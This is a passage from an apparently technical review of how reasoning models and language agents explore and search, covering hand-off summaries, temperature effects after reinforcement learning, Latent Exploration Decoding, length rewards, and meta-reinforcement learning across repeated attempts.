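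These models settle on a peak or a branch almost immediately, whereas QwQ, in its trace on the ellipse problem, went through 25 lines of reasoning without settling on one. A general tendency to explore too much or too little therefore cannot explain both failures. The lack of a penalty on tokens cannot explain the early commitment either, because the models had a fixed number of queries and used them in the wrong places.

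### Keeping track of what has happened

Krishnamurthy's one good configuration depended on an outside summary, and JafariRaviz and colleagues also got better results with one. They periodically replaced the history with a short hand-off note. On the hill task, the note listed the points already queried and the gaps between them. With six notes, a small Qwen model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.62. Everything in the note was already in the history, so the model had the information before and did not use it. This fits the part of the habit account that concerns poor tracking. But the note also supplied most of a search strategy by listing the unexplored gaps.

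*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested models in mazes with switches whose effects the player has to infer. Kimi and Qwen models used more than twenty times as many output tokens per newly discovered tile as Claude and covered more of the maze, but each solved only one episode, while Claude solved four. Turning on extended thinking raised the number of solved mazes only from 27 to 30 of 45. Claude's median reasoning was 234 tokens after a move that changed nothing and 579 after a move that made progress. A model that acted on its beliefs should think most when a result contradicts them. Part of the difference may not reflect a flaw in the search, though, because a successful move reveals new things to reason about.

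For data agents, more reasoning increased tool use in one model but barely changed it in another. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) measured how often models answered a data question without using any tool. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 did this on 24% of tasks with reasoning off, 8% at medium effort and 3% at high. GPT-5.5 did it on 96% of tasks at low effort, and higher effort had little effect on that rate. Only a multi-agent setup that required outside evidence got it to use tools. GPT-5.5's behavior can be called a habit, but it is a habit of acting and has little to do with words like "wait".

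The failures also differ between developers. In the puzzle scenarios of *Beyond One Path* (2026), Claude and Qwen models proposed many ideas but had trouble turning them into solutions that worked in different ways, while GPT and Llama models proposed too few. Llama models explored actively but did not reliably use their failures. These models may not all have learned the same search procedure.

### Narrower output after training

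One consequence of outcome training is that raising the temperature may not help a model that answers the same question many times. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in up to sixteen attempts. A higher temperature raised this share for older reasoning models, such as QwQ-32B, but made little difference or lowered it for newer ones, such as Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL and the reasoning versions of Qwen3. It still helped the ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but not its reasoning version.

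Tan and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning that rewards correct attempts relative to wrong ones and so concentrates probability on a few continuations. In the reasoning models, the most likely next token typically had more than 90% of the probability, so changing the temperature has little effect on which token is sampled.

An invented example shows why training rewards this. Suppose a model has two methods for a type of problem, exactly one of which works on any given problem. Method A works 60% of the time and method B 40%. A model that always uses A solves 60% of questions, whether it gets one attempt or sixteen. A model that chooses at random is right on only 50% of single attempts but solves nearly every question within sixteen. Training scores each attempt separately, so always using A earns more reward. The model has become narrow because narrowness earned more reward,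 and the free-token account explains this point well.

The uncertainty has not vanished from the network. If one reads a prediction for the next token from an intermediate layer, the probabilities are more spread out. Latent Exploration Decoding, the method that Tan and colleagues propose, uses this without any further training:

1. It takes the likeliest few tokens according to the final layer.
2. It adds up the probabilities that the last several layers assign to those tokens, starting from the final layer and working back, and keeps the combination with the most even spread.
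3. When the final layer is confident, it samples in the normal way. When it isn't, it samples from the more even combination.
4. It does this only during the reasoning and returns to normal sampling for the answer.

Across five models and six benchmarks, the average gain was 0.61 points for a single attempt and 1.03 points for at least one success in sixteen attempts. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, success within sixteen attempts rose from 89.19% to 89.86%, recovering about 6% of the questions it had missed. These small gains do not establish how much exploration the training removed. QwQ-32B was also trained with reinforcement learning, yet it still responded to temperature.

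These figures measure variety between separate traces, and low variety between them doesn't show that the search within a trace is narrow. A model can be nearly deterministic from token to token and still try ten approaches in one trace if "alternatively" is the most likely next word at ten points.

### Rewarding longer exploration

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, went against the trend towards shorter traces and rewarded longer ones, but only where the model had failed. For each training question, they measured the length of the original model's response and set a target somewhat above it. The length reward is

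$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} -\eta\,(L_{\text{target}} - L) & \text{if the answer is wrong and } L < L_{\text{target}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *L* is the length of the attempt and η sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the original response had 3,000 tokens and the target is 4,000. A wrong attempt of 3,200 tokens loses 800η, while a wrong attempt of 4,000 tokens or a correct attempt of any length loses nothing. A second penalty applies when the same short run of tokens recurs too often, to stop the model from reaching the target length by repeating itself.

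Compared with ordinary training, the method raised accuracy by an average of 4.4% on tasks like those in training and 2.7% on others. This is evidence against the strong form of the free-token account. If outcome training had already found the best search for a reward that ignores length, a bonus for length could not have improved accuracy. Perhaps ordinary training would have reached the same accuracy with more steps, but both length and accuracy had stopped rising under the standard algorithm.

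The theory behind the method is weaker than the result. Wang, Yan and colleagues prove that the probability of a response of length *L* is below $(1-\varepsilon)^{L-1}$ for some constant ε, and conclude that models rarely sample long responses. But the bound is restrictive only if ε is large. If ε is 0.0001, a response of 10,000 tokens can still have a probability of up to 37%. They also count a model's "states" as the distinct short runs of tokens in a trace, and report that under ordinary training this count grows more slowly than length, so that the extra length fills with repetition. Some of this repetition is inevitable, because any long text reuses common phrases.

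The length reward also relies on hindsight that the model lacks when it answers a new question. To write more only where it would otherwise fail, the model has to estimate whether it is failing. Wei and colleagues' editing method requires the same estimate, since it rewards stopping once the answer is right. The length reward mainly raises accuracy, while the editing method reduces token use. Together, these results suggest that the models' main fault is putting effort into the wrong questions rather than using too much or too little overall, though the two studies used different models.

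### Training agents across several attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied meta-reinforcement learning to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that acts in an environment. The model makes up to three attempts at each task, writes a reflection after each one, and keeps the attempts and reflections in its context. Success on the first attempt counts in full, and each further attempt multiplies the value of success by γ = 0.6.

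Suppose a cautious policy succeeds on the first attempt half the time and repeats the same mistake when it fails. An exploratory policy succeeds only 30% of the time at first but learns enough to succeed on 80% of second attempts. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards one attempt at a time, the cautious policy wins by 0.5 to 0.3. With γ at 0.6, the exploratory policy is worth

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 \approx 0.64$$

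and wins. With γ at 0.2 it is worth 0.41 and loses again. The factor therefore sets how much exploration pays.

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model gained little from trying again. In Minesweeper, one such baseline succeeded on 48.8% of boards with one attempt and 51.6% with three. Training across attempts beat ordinary training by 11 points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site, using the same number of training attempts.

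Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison on games that neither version of the model had seen in training. The table gives success on the third attempt for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Reward for a single attempt | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Reward for successes across three attempts | 0.55 | 0.59 |

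Single-attempt training doubled success in the maze but slightly lowered it in Mastermind, where a player has to use feedback from earlier guesses. It also taught the model some exploration. After failing a maze once, the model visited 4.1 new positions on its second attempt, compared with 1.6 before training and 4.7 after training across attempts. Calling Mastermind "unseen" is a little generous, because the training games included Wordle, in which the player also has to find a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. The maze is a better test of transfer, and the advantage of training across attempts is smaller there.

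*MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to games against other agents. Like E-RL², it rewards only the final attempt, so failed early attempts don't lower the reward.

More exploration is not always better, even for models trained to explore. When Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, prompted agents to try alternative actions on Android phone tasks, success fell in eight of twelve combinations of model size and training method. It fell at all three sizes for agents trained with Jiang and colleagues' method, in one case from 61.2% to 56.3%. Hua and colleagues instead reward exploration only when the estimated usefulness of the agent's memory after one more observation, discounted by two steps for the delay, exceeds its current estimated usefulness. If the discount is 0.9 per step, a new observation has to raise the estimate from 0.5 to above about 0.62 to be worth making. This is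 close to the value of computation, with a delay discount in place of a token penalty, and they report consistent improvements over existing methods.

### How far a trace resembles a meta-reinforcement learning episode

The comparison between a trace and a meta-reinforcement learning episode holds for the fixed weights, the text that serves as memory and the training across many tasks. The differences are just as important:

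| | Agent trained across attempts | Reasoning model writing one trace |
|---|---|---|
| What the model lacks at the start | Facts about the environment, such as where the walls are | The consequences of a question it can already read in full |
| Feedback on an attempt | The environment's response | The model's own checks |
| Start of a new attempt | The task resets, with the history in context | The text continues, mistakes included |
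| Price of another step | Part of a limited number of moves | Nothing below the length cap |

The first row matters most. A player can only find out which slot machine pays more by pulling the levers, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem already follows from the question and the model only has to work it out. Exploration in a trace is computation, so its results are only as reliable as the model's own steps. An agent that hits a wall learns a fact about its environment, but a model that rejects a good line of reasoning because of a slip reaches a false conclusion, which stays in the trace and can mislead later steps.

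The difference has the opposite effect in the switch mazes. More reasoning could not make up for an experiment the models had not run, so training on long traces may do little for tasks where the missing information has to come from the environment.

### Neither no search nor a general one

A model can allocate its effort badly and still be searching. With fifty machines, the slot-machine network that Duan and colleagues trained won fewer coins than the Gittins index, but far more than the 250 or so expected from random play, so it was plainly searching. Qwen3-8B was also searching when it left a workable branch and later returned to it, as it often did in the 24 Game. Behavior that stays the same whatever the earlier steps established would be evidence against search. The repeated checks on trivial sums come close to that, but recoveries from a mistaken first line do not.

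A model that searches well in one domain also may not have a general method. Duan and colleagues' network learned to play only slot machines. A reasoning model could have learned separate routines for algebra, counting problems and code, each tuned to what was rewarded in training, and still look like a general searcher on benchmarks of those three domains. Good allocation on familiar problems would therefore not settle whether a model has a general method, and neither does bad allocation.

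A somewhat stronger claim than Setlur and colleagues make is that outcome training on enough problems has already produced a general in-context learner. Such a learner should use feedback to improve from one attempt to the next on an unfamiliar kind of task. o1's result in Little Alchemy 2 gives this claim some support, but the drop in Mastermind after single-attempt training counts against it. The results on hidden peaks are mixed, since more reasoning helped GPT-5 nano and hurt GPT-5 mini. Training across attempts improved transfer to both of Lin and colleagues' unseen games, so the networks can learn more of this ability than ordinary outcome training taught them. But that evidence comes from five training games, two test games and models of at most 14 billion parameters.

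A more decisive experiment would test one model before and after outcome training on mathematics alone, giving it several attempts at unfamiliar interactive tasks. If the trained model did better on its first attempt but improved no more across attempts than before, the training taught it skills that carry over. If it also improved more between the first and third attempts, and this increase was smaller when the researchers replaced the feedback with feedback from another task, the training taught it something about how to learn.
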